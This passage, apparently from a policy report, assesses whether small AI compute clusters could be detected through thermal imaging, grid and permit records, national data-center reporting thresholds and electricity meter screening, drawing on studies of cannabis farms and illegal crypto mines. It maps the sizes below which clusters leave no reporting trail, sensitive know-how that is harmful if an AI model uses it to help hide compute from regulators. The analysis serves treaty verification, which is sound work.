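Thermal images are more useful when analysts already know what a site is for. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a trial in which analysts combined HotSat-1 images with optical images and open sources, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that HotSat-2 has since captured activity at an oil refinery in Cuba two days before the authorities announced it. In both cases, analysts knew which facility to watch and what its activity would mean, whereas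 an inspector searching for small clusters knows neither at the start.

### Satellite studies of data centers

Two recent studies use satellites to estimate how much data centers warm the land. Neither had passed peer review when it appeared, and both concern sites much larger than a megawatt.

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) did the broader study, *The data heat island effect*, using temperatures from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, on a 500-metre grid for 2004 to 2024. They selected 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas from a database of more than 11,000 and compared surface temperatures before and after each site started operating. Temperatures rose by 2.07 °C on average, and by between 0.3 and 9.1 °C at individual sites. They also reported a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

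The comparison does not separate the heat of the servers from the effect of building on open land, so it does not show that satellites could find quite modest data centers by their waste heat. Masley shows that 25,000 square metres of roof and paving, 20 °C hotter than the grass it replaced, would raise the average temperature of a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C even with every server switched off.

Peter Judge makes the same objection in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026), written for the Uptime Institute, a data center industry body. He says most of the sites in the study draw around 10 to 20 MW. For a 15 MW site whose heat is spread over one 500-metre pixel, Masley's generous 5 percent gives a rise of about 0.24 °C, roughly a ninth of what Marinoni and colleagues found.

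The critics have not explained why the temperature jumps in the month when operations start, even though roofs and car parks usually go in earlier. Masley calls this a mystery and suspects that the opening dates in the database are unreliable. Waste heat is also a poor explanation for the jump, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years.

The other study, published by the Pulitzer Center, tries to separate the two effects. Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan journalism group, examined a data center in Pando that belongs to the state telecommunications company Antel and has a maximum capacity of 12 MW. The journalists used Landsat readings from before construction (2000 to 2013) and after opening (2017 to 2025). Their statistical model accounted for vegetation, built surfaces, distance from the building and the period. They used two nearby warehouses as controls.

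After opening, the site was 2.1 °C hotter than its surroundings. The journalists attributed 0.2 °C to a background trend and most of the remaining 1.9 °C to the loss of vegetation. That left 0.32 °C for the servers and their cooling. They also found that the temperature stayed nearly constant within 150 metres of the data center but fell steadily with distance from the warehouses.

This is better evidence of waste heat than the MODIS study, and Pando is the smallest site for which either study isolates such an effect. The journalists put the probability of a chance result below one in a billion, but the true probability is probably much higher. They analysed 32,861 readings on Landsat's 30-metre grid, where each 100-metre measurement affects about eleven grid cells. Neighbouring readings from the same day also share the same weather, so the number of independent measurements is much smaller.

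If warming is proportional to power, the Pando result suggests that a 1 MW site would add roughly 0.03 °C and a 100 kW site 0.003 °C. The data center in that study never ran at full capacity, so the true warming per megawatt may be two or three times higher. Detecting a signal one-twelfth as strong with the same confidence takes 144 (12²) times as many independent readings, and the Pando study already used 25 years of images.

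Other measurements do not cover smaller sites. HAQAST (2025), a NASA health and air quality team, found that a data center in Atlanta was warmer than the surrounding infrastructure in a Landsat 8 image. A single image cannot show how much of the temperature difference comes from the roof.

The Arizona researchers measured the temperature of air rather than surfaces, using sensors on cars driven simultaneously upwind and downwind of four data centers. Air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, and they detected the warming up to a third of a mile away. Their smallest site drew 36 MW. If warming were proportional to power, 0.7 °C from 36 MW would correspond to about 0.02 °C from 1 MW, although a car could pass much closer to a small building.

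### Heat at night and in winter

If a cluster's warm rooftop unit looks the same as an ordinary one on a summer afternoon, an inspector could look again late on a winter night. Most offices need little or no cooling then, but a cluster still has to get rid of nearly all the heat it produces. Warm equipment is also easier to detect at night because there is no direct sunlight.

This would rule out many offices, schools and small shops. It works much less well against supermarkets, because their refrigerators run all night and release heat outdoors. Refrigeration in the average American grocery store draws about 55 kW. A refrigerator releases both the electricity it uses and the heat it removes from the food cases. If it removes 2 kW of heat for every kilowatt of electricity, the total is:

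55 kW × (1 + 2) = 165 kW

An ordinary supermarket may release more heat at night than a 100 kW cluster. The winter figure would be lower, because refrigeration needs less power in cold weather and some stores use the heat to warm the building, but it could still be close to 100 kW.

Hospitals pose a similar problem near the top of the sub-megawatt range. Ventilation uses about 250 kW in the average hospital, and much of it pushes warm air out through roof vents at all hours. In winter, the boiler flues are hot too. An inspector would find warm equipment on a hospital roof on almost any night of the year.

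Ordinary buildings also leak heat in winter. An older building might need 30 watts of heating per square metre of floor in cold weather. With 3,300 square metres of floor, it would lose about 100 kW through its roof, walls, windows and vents. This heat is more spread out than a condenser's, so an image at 3.5-metre resolution could help tell them apart, but one at 100-metre resolution could not.

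A warm patch on one night also says little about whether the heat is steady. HotSat-2 crosses the equator around noon, according to WMO's *Satellite* record (the World Meteorological Organization), so its night passes come around midnight. If an inspector wants eight clear views of each building and half the nights are cloudy, one metropolitan region needs:

625 scenes × 16 attempts = 10,000 scenes

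The inspector would then have a list of buildings that release heat around the clock. These are largely the same buildings that use electricity steadily, estimated earlier at around 100,000 in the United States for a load of about 100 kW. A night survey could therefore replace missing electricity records, but it would add much less if the inspector already has them.

### Aircraft and drones

Thermal cameras on aircraft work the same way but from much closer. At a height of 100 metres, each pixel of a common drone camera covers a square about 10 centimetres wide, so a condenser one metre square fills about 100 pixels. An operator can see which fans on a roof are running.

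That is enough for a rough estimate of the heat. Suppose one condenser fan moves five cubic metres of air per second and the air leaves 10 K warmer than it entered. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg and takes roughly 1 kilojoule per kilogram to warm by one kelvin, so:

5 × 1.2 × 1 × 10 = 60 kW per fan

Two such fans would carry away the heat of a 100 kW cluster. The camera measures the temperature of the metal around the outlet, not the air, and the operator has to guess the airflow from the model of the unit. The heat estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, but it would still be accurate enough to distinguish a 100 kW load from a 1 MW one.

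Companies already use airborne thermal imaging on a large scale. *Aerial Infrared Health Monitoring of Solar Photovoltaic Farms at Scale* (Corley, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of thousands of North American solar sites that used software to detect hot spots, which indicate faulty panels. The surveyors know where the solar farms are, and a working panel provides a normal temperature for comparison, whereas commercial roofs vary far more than solar panels do.

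A warm patch can have many harmless causes. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) lists studies that used thermal cameras on drones or aircraft to find heat lost through windows, defects in walls and moisture in flat roofs. An inspector surveying a city for clusters would come across all of these.

Police have the most relevant experience, because they have used thermal cameras for decades to look for indoor cannabis farms, where powerful lamps produce a lot of heat. In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they suspected of being a cannabis farm. They had reports of visitors at odd hours, the building had visible wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a considerable source of heat. Inside, they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. Mining machines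 often draw 1 to 3 kW each, so the load was probably 100 to 300 kW, well within the range of a small AI cluster.

The drone correctly detected unusual heat from the building, but the police guessed wrong about the source. One case can't show how often this happens, especially since mistakes like this are more likely to make the news than routine searches. The case does show that a thermal camera can help pick out a 100 kW site when police already have other reasons to look at the building.

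### Thermal imaging and the law in the United States

American law limits how the government can use these cameras on homes. In January 1992, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. They scanned it from a car early one morning and found that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and the neighbouring homes. They used the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

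The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the scan was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the agents needed a warrant to use the camera. The rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home that officials could otherwise learn only by going inside.

The ruling leaves more room for scans of commercial buildings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, distinguished the home from an industrial complex, which the Court had allowed officials to photograph from the air in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Court did not decide whether officials may take thermal images of a warehouse or office without a warrant. A survey of a whole city would raise the issue directly because it would capture homes as well as businesses.

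The phrase "general public use" may also mean something different now. Few people owned a thermal camera in 1992, but anyone can now buy one that plugs into a phone for a few hundred dollars. A government could argue that such devices no longer fall under the rule, though the Court also wrote that it wanted to protect homes from more advanced technology. Other countries have their own search and privacy laws, so an international agreement would have to settle separately where inspectors may point a thermal camera.

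## Grid connections, permits and the sizes at which reporting begins

Paperwork can reveal a cluster without any sensor. An owner who needs a larger electricity supply must request it from the utility, and major electrical or cooling work usually requires a local permit. Several governments also require data centers above a certain size to report to them. Most of these requirements depend on how many kilowatts the site needs.

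### From the power line to the main breaker

A substation lowers the voltage from long-distance transmission lines and feeds local distribution lines, which often run at 12,470 volts in the United States. Near the building, a transformer lowers the voltage again, usually to 208 or 480 volts for American businesses and 400 volts for European ones. Cables run from the transformer to a meter and a main circuit breaker. Electricians call this supply the building's service, and its rating in amperes (amps) limits how much current the building can draw.

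Most commercial services are three-phase, which means that three live wires carry alternating currents whose peaks come a third of a cycle apart. The power they deliver is:

kW = √3 × volts × amps × power factor ÷ 1,000

The power factor is the fraction of the current that does useful work, roughly speaking. It is close to 1 for modern servers, and the calculations here use 0.95. A 480-volt, 400-amp service can therefore deliver:

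√3 × 480 × 400 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 316 kW

American electrical codes generally limit a load that runs for three hours or more to 80 percent of the breaker's rating, so a cluster that runs day and night could use about 253 kW of the 316. The last column of the next table is this continuous limit divided by 13.3 kW, the nameplate power of an eight-chip H100 server with cooling included at a PUE of 1.3.

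| Three-phase service | Full rating | Continuous limit | H100s it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 V, 100 A | 34 kW | 27 kW | 16 |
| 208 V, 400 A | 137 kW | 110 kW | 64 |
| 208 V, 800 A | 274 kW | 219 kW | 128 |
| 480 V, 400 A | 316 kW | 253 kW | 152 |
| 480 V, 800 A | 632 kW | 505 kW | 304 |
| 480 V, 1,600 A | 1,264 kW | 1,011 kW | 608 |
| 480 V, 3,000 A | 2,369 kW | 1,896 kW | 1,136 |

Sixteen H100s just fit on a 100-amp service, which a small shop might have. The 104-chip cluster needs 800 amps at 208 volts or 400 amps at 480 volts. The 512-chip cluster needs a 1,600-amp service, which suits a large supermarket or a mid-size office building. These figures assume that the cluster has the service to itself. In a shared building, a cluster can use only the capacity that other tenants and equipment don't use.

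### When the utility has to know

If a building's existing electrical service has enough spare capacity, an electrician can add circuits for a cluster without any change to the utility's equipment. In most American cities, this work requires a permit, which typically records the address, the contractor and the size of the new circuits. An inspector checks that the wiring is safe but has no particular reason to ask what the computers will do.

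If a cluster needs more power than the building's electrical service can deliver, its operator has to apply to the utility, whose engineers check whether the transformer and cables can carry the extra load. Transformers are rated in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and a load's kVA is its power in kilowatts divided by its power factor. The 104-chip cluster needs 172 kW, or about 181 kVA, which a standard 225 kVA transformer can supply. The 512-chip cluster needs 893 kVA and would probably get its own 1,000 kVA transformer, housed in a steel cabinet on a concrete pad next to the building.

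Utilities handle requests like these routinely, and a new supermarket or factory extension goes through the same steps. The application can be more informative than a meter reading because utilities often ask about the type of business and the equipment it will run. An owner who answers honestly will say that the load is a data center. Utilities normally keep these files private, so an inspector would need legal access to them.

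The next limit is the distribution line. A 12,470-volt line that carries up to 400 amps can deliver about 8.2 MW to all the customers along it. Two H100 servers would take 0.3 percent of that, and the 512-chip cluster about 10 percent. An engineer would check the larger request against the line's existing load, and the utility might have to replace equipment if the line has little spare capacity. The utility can usually handle such a request with a local review.

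A sub-megawatt cluster requires neither a formal study of the wider grid nor its own substation. The threshold for these studies differs between utilities but is generally several megawatts or more. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw up to 16.6 MW, twice what the line in this example can carry, so it would need several lines or its own substation. The largest data centers connect directly to the transmission grid. Before they do, engineers simulate how the new load would affect power flows, voltages and the grid's ability to recover from a fault, which can take many months. These data centers also need a substation, one of the features Epoch AI looks for in satellite images.

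### Permits for generators and cooling

Backup generators can leave a more useful record than wiring because they pollute the air. Air-quality regulators in California generally require a permit for emergency diesel engines above 50 horsepower (about 37 kW). A generator for 16 H100s would be near that size.

The EU's Medium Combustion Plant Directive of 2015 applies from a rated thermal input of 1 MW, which is the rate at which a plant burns fuel energy at full power. A diesel generator that turns 38 percent of its fuel energy into electricity reaches this limit at 380 kW of electrical output, enough for about 230 H100s with cooling. A generator sized for the 512-chip cluster would exceed the limit, but one for 104 chips would not. Governments must publish a register of these plants that includes the address, fuel, expected running hours and operator's line of business. A company that sells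 computing would be listed under computing, and a university under education.

A generator record shows that someone wanted to keep a load running through a power cut, but hospitals, telephone exchanges and many large offices have generators for the same reason. Some AI clusters may have no generator, because a training run that saves its progress can restart after an outage.

Cooling permits have a similar limitation. American cities commonly require a permit to install a rooftop air conditioner, and the application lists its capacity, but an ordinary office may need as much cooling as a 100 kW cluster. Because water from cooling towers can spread Legionnaires' disease, New York keeps a register of the towers and British owners must notify the local authority. But clusters below a megawatt rarely use towers, so these registers would include very few clusters of that size.

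Permit records are also scattered across the roughly 20,000 American towns, cities and counties that issue building permits, many with their own forms and databases. An inspector with an address could look up the work permitted there. Searching all of the records for clusters would be much harder, since most describe only a breaker panel or an air conditioner.

### The European Union's 500-kilowatt line

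Laws specific to data centers avoid this problem because the operator has to say what the site is. The most detailed is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires an annual report from every data center with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW. Installed IT power demand is the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. Fifty H100 servers, or 400 chips, reach the threshold at nameplate power, and such a site would draw about 660 kW with cooling.

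Operators send the report to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme, by 15 May each year. It covers:

- the owner, the operator, the municipality and the date the site opened
- installed IT power, floor area, and electricity use for the whole site and for the computers alone
- water use, waste heat, refrigerants and renewable energy
- server performance, storage capacity and network traffic

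None of the fields records whether the site runs AI. The closest is server performance, but operators may take that score from a table of CPU part numbers, so it gives little information about the accelerators.

An official could still make a good guess from two of the other figures. The 512-chip cluster has 653 kW of servers in about 16 racks. If each rack takes up three square metres, including its share of the aisle, the room has 13.6 kW per square metre. An ordinary server room with 8 kW racks would have 2.7 kW per square metre. Scientific supercomputers are dense too, so the official would have only a short list of sites to ask about.

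Only officials could do this, because the regulation keeps reports on individual sites confidential. The Commission can see all of them, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public gets national and EU totals, such as the number of reporting sites in each size class. Averages for a size class appear only if it has at least three data centers.

The regulation also covers computer rooms in buildings used mainly for something else, such as offices. The operator then reports only the floor area that the computers and their supporting equipment occupy. In a colocation center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the company that runs the building must report. A small cluster there becomes part of the building's total.

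EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, marks the 2024 regulation as changed since its adoption. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), dated 26 March 2026, would set up a rating scheme for data centers and amend the reporting rules. The draft annexes (European Commission, 2026) would replace the municipality code with a code for a NUTS3 region, a statistical area that typically has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. Anyone using the data center database to find a site would then depend more on the operator's contact details.

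### Germany's lower line, and how many sites report

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in force since November 2023, has a lower threshold than the EU rule. Its definition of a data center, quoted by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2024), starts at 300 kW of non-redundant connected load, which excludes spare equipment. If that figure includes cooling at a PUE of 1.3, about 180 H100s reach it. The act also applies to companies that run at least 50 kW of their own equipment inside a covered data center, and five H100 servers draw that much. This is the only threshold described here that is close to the size of the small clusters in proposed AI treaties.

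According to the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026), the cabinet approved a draft on 24 June 2026 that would raise the main threshold to 500 kW of installed IT capacity. The new figure excludes cooling, so the increase is larger than it looks. At a PUE of 1.3, 500 kW of IT equipment corresponds to a 650 kW site, so the threshold would rise from about 180 H100s to about 400.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026) reports a first debate on 24 September and the government's aim to stop exceeding EU requirements. A final vote was expected in November.

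Germany's mandatory register, which the economics ministry first published in August, is also incomplete. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article that criticises the planned changes, counts 319 data centers listed by name and 166 that reported anonymously, out of an estimated 1,000 that had to report. So about half reported, and the public can identify only about a third. Many operators did not comply even though they run legal businesses with little to hide. According to cloudmagazin, the federal office in charge of enforcement has announced more spot checks.

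The same article cites an estimate of 2,000 German data centers with a connected load above 100 kW. If that is right, lowering the threshold from 300 to 100 kW would roughly double the number of sites that have to report. But the estimate comes from voluntary industry surveys and probably misses many small sites.

LobbyControl, a German campaign group, seems to contradict this when it says the act's efficiency duties cover less than 1 percent of the country's data centers. Both claims can be true if the group counts very small server rooms. One thousand sites would be less than 1 percent of any total above 100,000, and the American building survey found 116,000 buildings with a data center, most of them small.

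### Britain, Texas and Singapore

The British government wants to regulate data centers as essential services, mainly to protect them from cyberattacks and outages. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover sites with at least 1 MW of rated IT load, according to the government's *Data centres* factsheet, updated in March 2026. With cooling, such a site draws more than a megawatt, so no sub-megawatt cluster would qualify on size. For a data center that a company runs only for its own needs, the threshold would be 10 MW, enough for about 7,800 H100s.

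Operators would have three months after designation to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, their name, address and contact details. The government could require more details later. Ofcom could also demand information, interview staff and enter the premises. These powers would be valuable to an AI inspector, but only at sites the inspector already knows about. Data centers run by intelligence agencies would be exempt.

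Small sites could still come under part of the law. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that a smaller data center might count as a critical supplier if essential services depended on it. That test depends on a site's customers, and a private AI cluster might have none. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes that the Bill, unlike the EU regulation, excludes small server rooms and facilities that are not purpose-built.

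The Bill had reached the report stage in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government tabled another amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The data center rules also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025 to protect the state's power grid, has a far higher threshold of 75 MW. New customers of that size must tell the utility whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state and what backup generation they have on site. At nameplate power, 75 MW is enough to run and cool about 45,000 H100s.

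Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that requires licences for major data centers. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need one (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). A count of only 70 probably leaves out small server rooms.

| Rule | Threshold | About how many H100s | What operators report, and to whom | Question about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
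| EU regulation, March 2024 | 500 kW of IT power | 400 | Energy, water, equipment and traffic, to a European database | No |
| German act, November 2023 | 300 kW connected load | 180 | Energy and efficiency data, to a national register | None known |
| German draft, June 2026 | 500 kW of IT power | 400 | A reduced version of the above | None known |
| UK Bill, data centers with outside customers | 1 MW of IT load | 790 | Contact details and serious incidents, to Ofcom | No |
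| UK Bill, company's own data center | 10 MW of IT load | 7,800 | Same | No |
| Texas law, June 2025 | 75 MW total | 45,000 | Similar requests and backup power, to the utility | No |

The US government's Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS) provides no equivalent. It samples buildings larger than 1,000 square feet, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes statistics rather than addresses.

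### Records at each cluster size

The next table combines the connection steps, permits and reporting laws for a cluster that has its own site and an owner who follows the rules.

| H100s | Public record | Utility record apart from bills | Confidential report to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | At most a routine local permit | Usually none | None |
| 104 | Routine local permits | An application, if the service is too small | None |
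| 512 | Local permits, Germany's register, EU generator registers | An application and probably a new transformer | EU database |
| 1,000 | Same as for 512 | An application, new transformers and a check of the local line | EU database, and Ofcom if the site has outside customers |
| 10,000 | Planning documents and generator permits | A grid study and several lines or a substation | EU database and Ofcom |

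A cluster of 16 H100s may leave no record that mentions computers. At around 100, the most likely such record is an application to the utility, which exists only if the building needed a larger supply. Reports that identify the site as a data center begin at between 180 and 400 H100s in Europe, and at much larger sizes in Britain and Texas.

These chip counts will rise as hardware improves, because the thresholds are all in kilowatts or megawatts. The newer eight-chip server described earlier draws 14 kW and counts as 18 H100-equivalents. Thirty-five of them stay under the EU's 500 kW line, so a site could have 630 H100-equivalents without its owner having to report it, compared with about 390 using H100s.

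## What electricity records reveal, and what illegal crypto mines teach

An electricity meter records how much power a building actually uses, rather than the equipment its owner plans to install, which appears in building permits and utility applications. Many utilities now keep readings taken every 15 to 60 minutes for every customer, known as interval meter data, and a computer can search them at little cost. Utilities and researchers have searched these data for crypto mines and indoor cannabis farms, which can draw as much power as a small AI cluster.

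### How a utility could screen its customers

A utility looking for steady computing loads could calculate four things for each meter:

- The load factor shows how flat the demand is, with a value near 1 for a steady load.
- The night-to-day ratio is the average draw between 1 and 5 a.m. divided by the average draw between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays. It is low for a building that empties in the evening.
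- The weather response is the rise in average demand between a mild week and one that is 10 °C hotter. Buildings that cool people or food usually respond more than buildings that mostly power computers.
- A step increase is a lasting jump in average demand from one month to the next, which can show when new equipment arrived.

The next table applies the first three to hypothetical weeks for an office, a supermarket and a cluster. The office draws 190 kW when open and 57 kW otherwise, and the supermarket draws 145 kW and 55 kW, as estimated earlier. The cluster trains a model all week at an average of 100 kW, of which 23 kW goes to cooling and electrical losses. For the hot week, we assume that the extra ten degrees add 40 kW to the office while it is open, add 12 kW to the supermarket at all hours, and raise the cluster's 23 kW by a fifth.

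| | Office | Supermarket | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 100 kW | 114 kW | 100 kW |
| Peak draw | 190 kW | 145 kW | 108 kW |
| Load factor | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Night-to-day ratio | 0.30 | 0.38 | about 1 |
| Rise in a hot week | 13% | 11% | 5% |

The three buildings use similar amounts of electricity, so a monthly bill would barely distinguish them. The hourly readings do better:

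| Pair | Load factor | Night-to-day ratio | Weather response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and cluster | Separates | Separates | Separates |
| Supermarket and cluster | Separates weakly | Separates | Separates weakly |
| Office and supermarket | Separates | Barely separates | Does not separate |

This result depends on the supermarket's demand dropping at night and the cluster's staying steady. If staff restock the shelves overnight with the lights on, and the store draws 100 kW after closing instead of 55, its load factor rises to 0.89 and its night-to-day ratio to 0.69. Suppose also that the cluster answers users' requests and has the load factor of 0.84 that Wilkins and colleagues simulated. If its demand falls as far below the average at night as it rises above it by day, its night-to-day ratio is about 0.68.

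These two loads have almost the same night-to-day ratio, and the supermarket is now the flatter of the two. A utility that flagged every meter with a load factor above 0.8 and a ratio above 0.65 would catch both clusters and the busy supermarket. With a year of readings, their responses to weather might still distinguish them. But the gap between 5 and about 9 percent could easily disappear in practice, because old air conditioners would make a cluster more sensitive to heat and good refrigeration would make a store less sensitive.

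Most cold stores, telephone exchanges, ordinary data centers and crypto mines would also pass the screen. The screen would remove offices, schools and small shops, leaving something like the 100,000 American buildings estimated earlier to use about 100 kW around the clock. At 1 MW, the list would be short enough for a utility to check by telephone.

Step increases help most when a cluster shares a meter with the building around it. If the sample office adds the 100 kW cluster, the combined load has a load factor of about 0.67 and a night-to-day ratio of 0.54, so it resembles that of an office with long hours. But average demand doubles, which is rare for an office from one month to the next. Two H100 servers would raise average demand by only 20 percent, as might a new tenant or a few car chargers. Detecting a step increase also requires readings from before the servers arrived.

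### Studies that searched meter data for cannabis and crypto mines

The most detailed search comes from UC Berkeley's *Licensed and Unlicensed Cultivation Across Ban and Permit Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of cannabis growing in California. Flowering cannabis needs 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, so an indoor farm's electricity demand jumps and drops at the same times every day.

The utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) supplied hourly readings for about 300,000 accounts from 2020 to 2023. For each account, the researchers took the 30 days of highest use in each year and calculated 16 measures. Nine gave the share of hours that fell within stretches of almost constant demand lasting at least 6, 8 or 12 hours, using three definitions of "almost constant". Six gave the share of readings close to the highest or lowest value, and the last measured how closely each day resembled the average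 day. A random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, used the 16 measures to estimate the probability that the customer grew cannabis.

Some of these measures would also help find AI clusters. A cluster on a long training run would score close to the maximum for hours of constant demand. A cannabis farm's load differs from a cluster's mainly because it switches off for half the day.

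UC Berkeley researchers tested the model 1,000 times on different splits of the data and reported strong precision (the share of flagged accounts that really grow cannabis) and recall (the share of growers it flags). The test was easier than a real search would be. The sample had 223 confirmed cannabis accounts, and the researchers dropped any that averaged less than 10 kWh. They also dropped ordinary accounts that averaged more than 2 kWh, except for sites they already knew to be energy-intensive. With hourly readings, these limits correspond to 10 kW and 2 kW. Most of the comparison accounts therefore used at most a fifth as much electricity as the smallest cannabis farm, so total use alone would have separated them from the farms.

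The researchers had asked PG&E to include data centers, hospitals, laundromats and agricultural processing plants for comparison. The data centers served only as examples of customers who don't grow cannabis. So the study did not test whether hourly readings can identify a data center, let alone an AI cluster.

Its treatment of rare targets applies directly to AI, though. Cannabis accounts made up 5 percent of the training data, a figure that UC Berkeley calls arbitrary because nobody knows the true share. A model trained this way gives probabilities that are too high when the target is rarer than that. The standard correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

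corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds of the target ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose the model gives a customer a 90 percent probability of being a grower. If 1 percent of customers are growers, the corrected probability is 63 percent. For a target found at one address in 100,000, the same score corresponds to a probability of 0.17 percent, so about one in 600 customers with that score would be a real case.

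Since the true share is unknown, UC Berkeley repeated the calculation for assumed shares from 0.25 to 1.75 percent. Its 2023 estimate for the South Central Valley, the region with the most indoor growing, ranged from 0.99 to 4.68 percent of accounts. The data are fairly good evidence that this region has more growing than the North Coast, but the total is very uncertain. UC Berkeley's *Indoor Cannabis Cultivation* (2025), a one-page summary of the work, therefore describes trends and regional differences and gives no statewide count. Anyone searching for AI clusters would know even less at the start about how many there are.

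Cannabis farms also have a daily rhythm in their electricity use that crypto mines lack. The Next Web (2018) noted this difference in an article on electricity theft in the Netherlands, where grid operators used to cannabis farms had begun to face bitcoin miners as well. Studies of crypto mines are therefore more comparable to the AI case, but those studies are smaller.

Several studies on detecting illegal miners come from Iran, where cheap electricity attracts them. *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025) used meter data from 58 customers of the power company in Markazi Province, some with miners and some without. The software broke each customer's readings into simpler patterns and used those to sort the customers. It sorted 74 percent correctly without any labelled examples, and 85 percent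 with them.

The 85 percent accuracy figure combines missed miners with false alarms, so it does not give the rate of either. If the method wrongly flagged 15 percent of ordinary customers, a utility with 100,000 of them would have 15,000 false alarms. Because the figure comes from only 58 customers, it could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

An earlier study with the same power company, Amiri and Askari's *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (2022), describes how Iranian power companies had found customers with miners hard to identify because many normal customers use electricity in much the same way. Amiri and Askari looked for combinations of meter readings that are common in one group but not the other, and report better accuracy than the company's existing tools.

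Smart meters can record voltage, reactive power and power factor as well as consumption, and some researchers have used these readings to confirm a suspected crypto miner. But according to Shakoor (2024), in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, water pumps and electric heaters give similar readings, and the resulting false alarms are the main weakness of the approach.

South Ural State University in Russia claims the highest accuracy, 98 percent, for a smart meter that forecasts a customer's consumption and spots miners, according to www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025). This figure is also the hardest to judge. The university is targeting people who have household contracts but connect up to 200 kW of equipment. A home rarely averages more than a few kilowatts, so a load near 200 kW would be obvious there without new software, but it would be unremarkable at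 a business.

Cannabis farms are also usually compared with homes, which makes them look easier to find than a cluster would be. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of illegal cannabis cultivation based on residential electricity usage behavior analysis*, compared cannabis loads simulated in a laboratory with readings from Irish households, and report that their method could separate the two. Officials looking for cannabis farms in British Columbia used a threshold of 93 kWh a day, an average of 3.9 kW. Some homes exceed that because of air conditioners, swimming pools or their size, according to Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops*. The average American commercial building draws 24 kW, six times the threshold.

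None of these studies tested its method on AI clusters. They suggest that searching meter records can work when the target's load has an unusual daily pattern or is far too large for its type of customer, but neither is usually true of a cluster in commercial premises.

### Four recent raids

Police and utilities have much more experience with illegal crypto mines than with hidden AI clusters. The mines in the next table all came to light in 2026. The power estimates assume 3.6 kW per mining machine, based on a Russian case described below. Mining GPUs vary more, so the Puebla estimate assumes 150 to 350 watts per GPU.

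| Place | Equipment | Approximate load | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samut Sakhon, Thailand | about 1,900 machines | 6.8 MW | more than a year |
| Pathum Thani, Thailand | 18 machines | 65 kW | reportedly more than two years |
| Johor, Malaysia | 71 machines at four addresses | 255 kW in total | about a month |
| Puebla, Mexico | about 300 GPUs | 45 to 105 kW | unknown |

The Samut Sakhon investigation began when engineers at a regional office of Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses. Thai Examiner reports that the warehouses paid 10,000 to 25,000 baht a month. The authority's governor said a legitimate mine with about 2,000 machines would pay around 22 million baht a month. At the newspaper's rate of 4 baht per kilowatt-hour, that buys a steady 7.5 MW, close to the estimate in the table. The stolen electricity was worth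 more than 280 million baht, nearly 13 months of such bills.

This was a huge theft, and the utility was losing money on it every day. It still went on for more than a year.

The Pathum Thani mine was about a hundredth of the size and lasted longer. Police searched a three-storey commercial building on 9 July and found 18 machines, though Thai Examiner also gives the number seized as 11. The building's electricity bill was 35.62 baht a month, about one US dollar, which investigators treated as a sign of theft. The mine's 65 kW would run and cool about 50 H100s in training, so of the four cases it is the closest in power to a cluster under discussion in AI treaties.

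Less is known about how the other two mines were found. In Johor, police raided four rented premises on 22 and 23 July and arrested three people, according to Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The Puebla mine was in the mountain town of Tlaola and probably took its power from the grid at a nearby hydroelectric dam. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* cites a Reuters report that it was the fourth such mine found in the region since early 2025. Of the four cases discussed here, it is the only one where reports mention GPUs.

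### Why theft shows up and a paid bill does not

Utilities find electricity theft by comparing what goes into part of the network with what the customers' meters record. For one transformer:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − energy on all customers' meters − expected losses

The next table shows this calculation for a transformer whose ordinary customers draw 190 kW on average, before and after adding a 100 kW load that is either unmetered or has a normal account.

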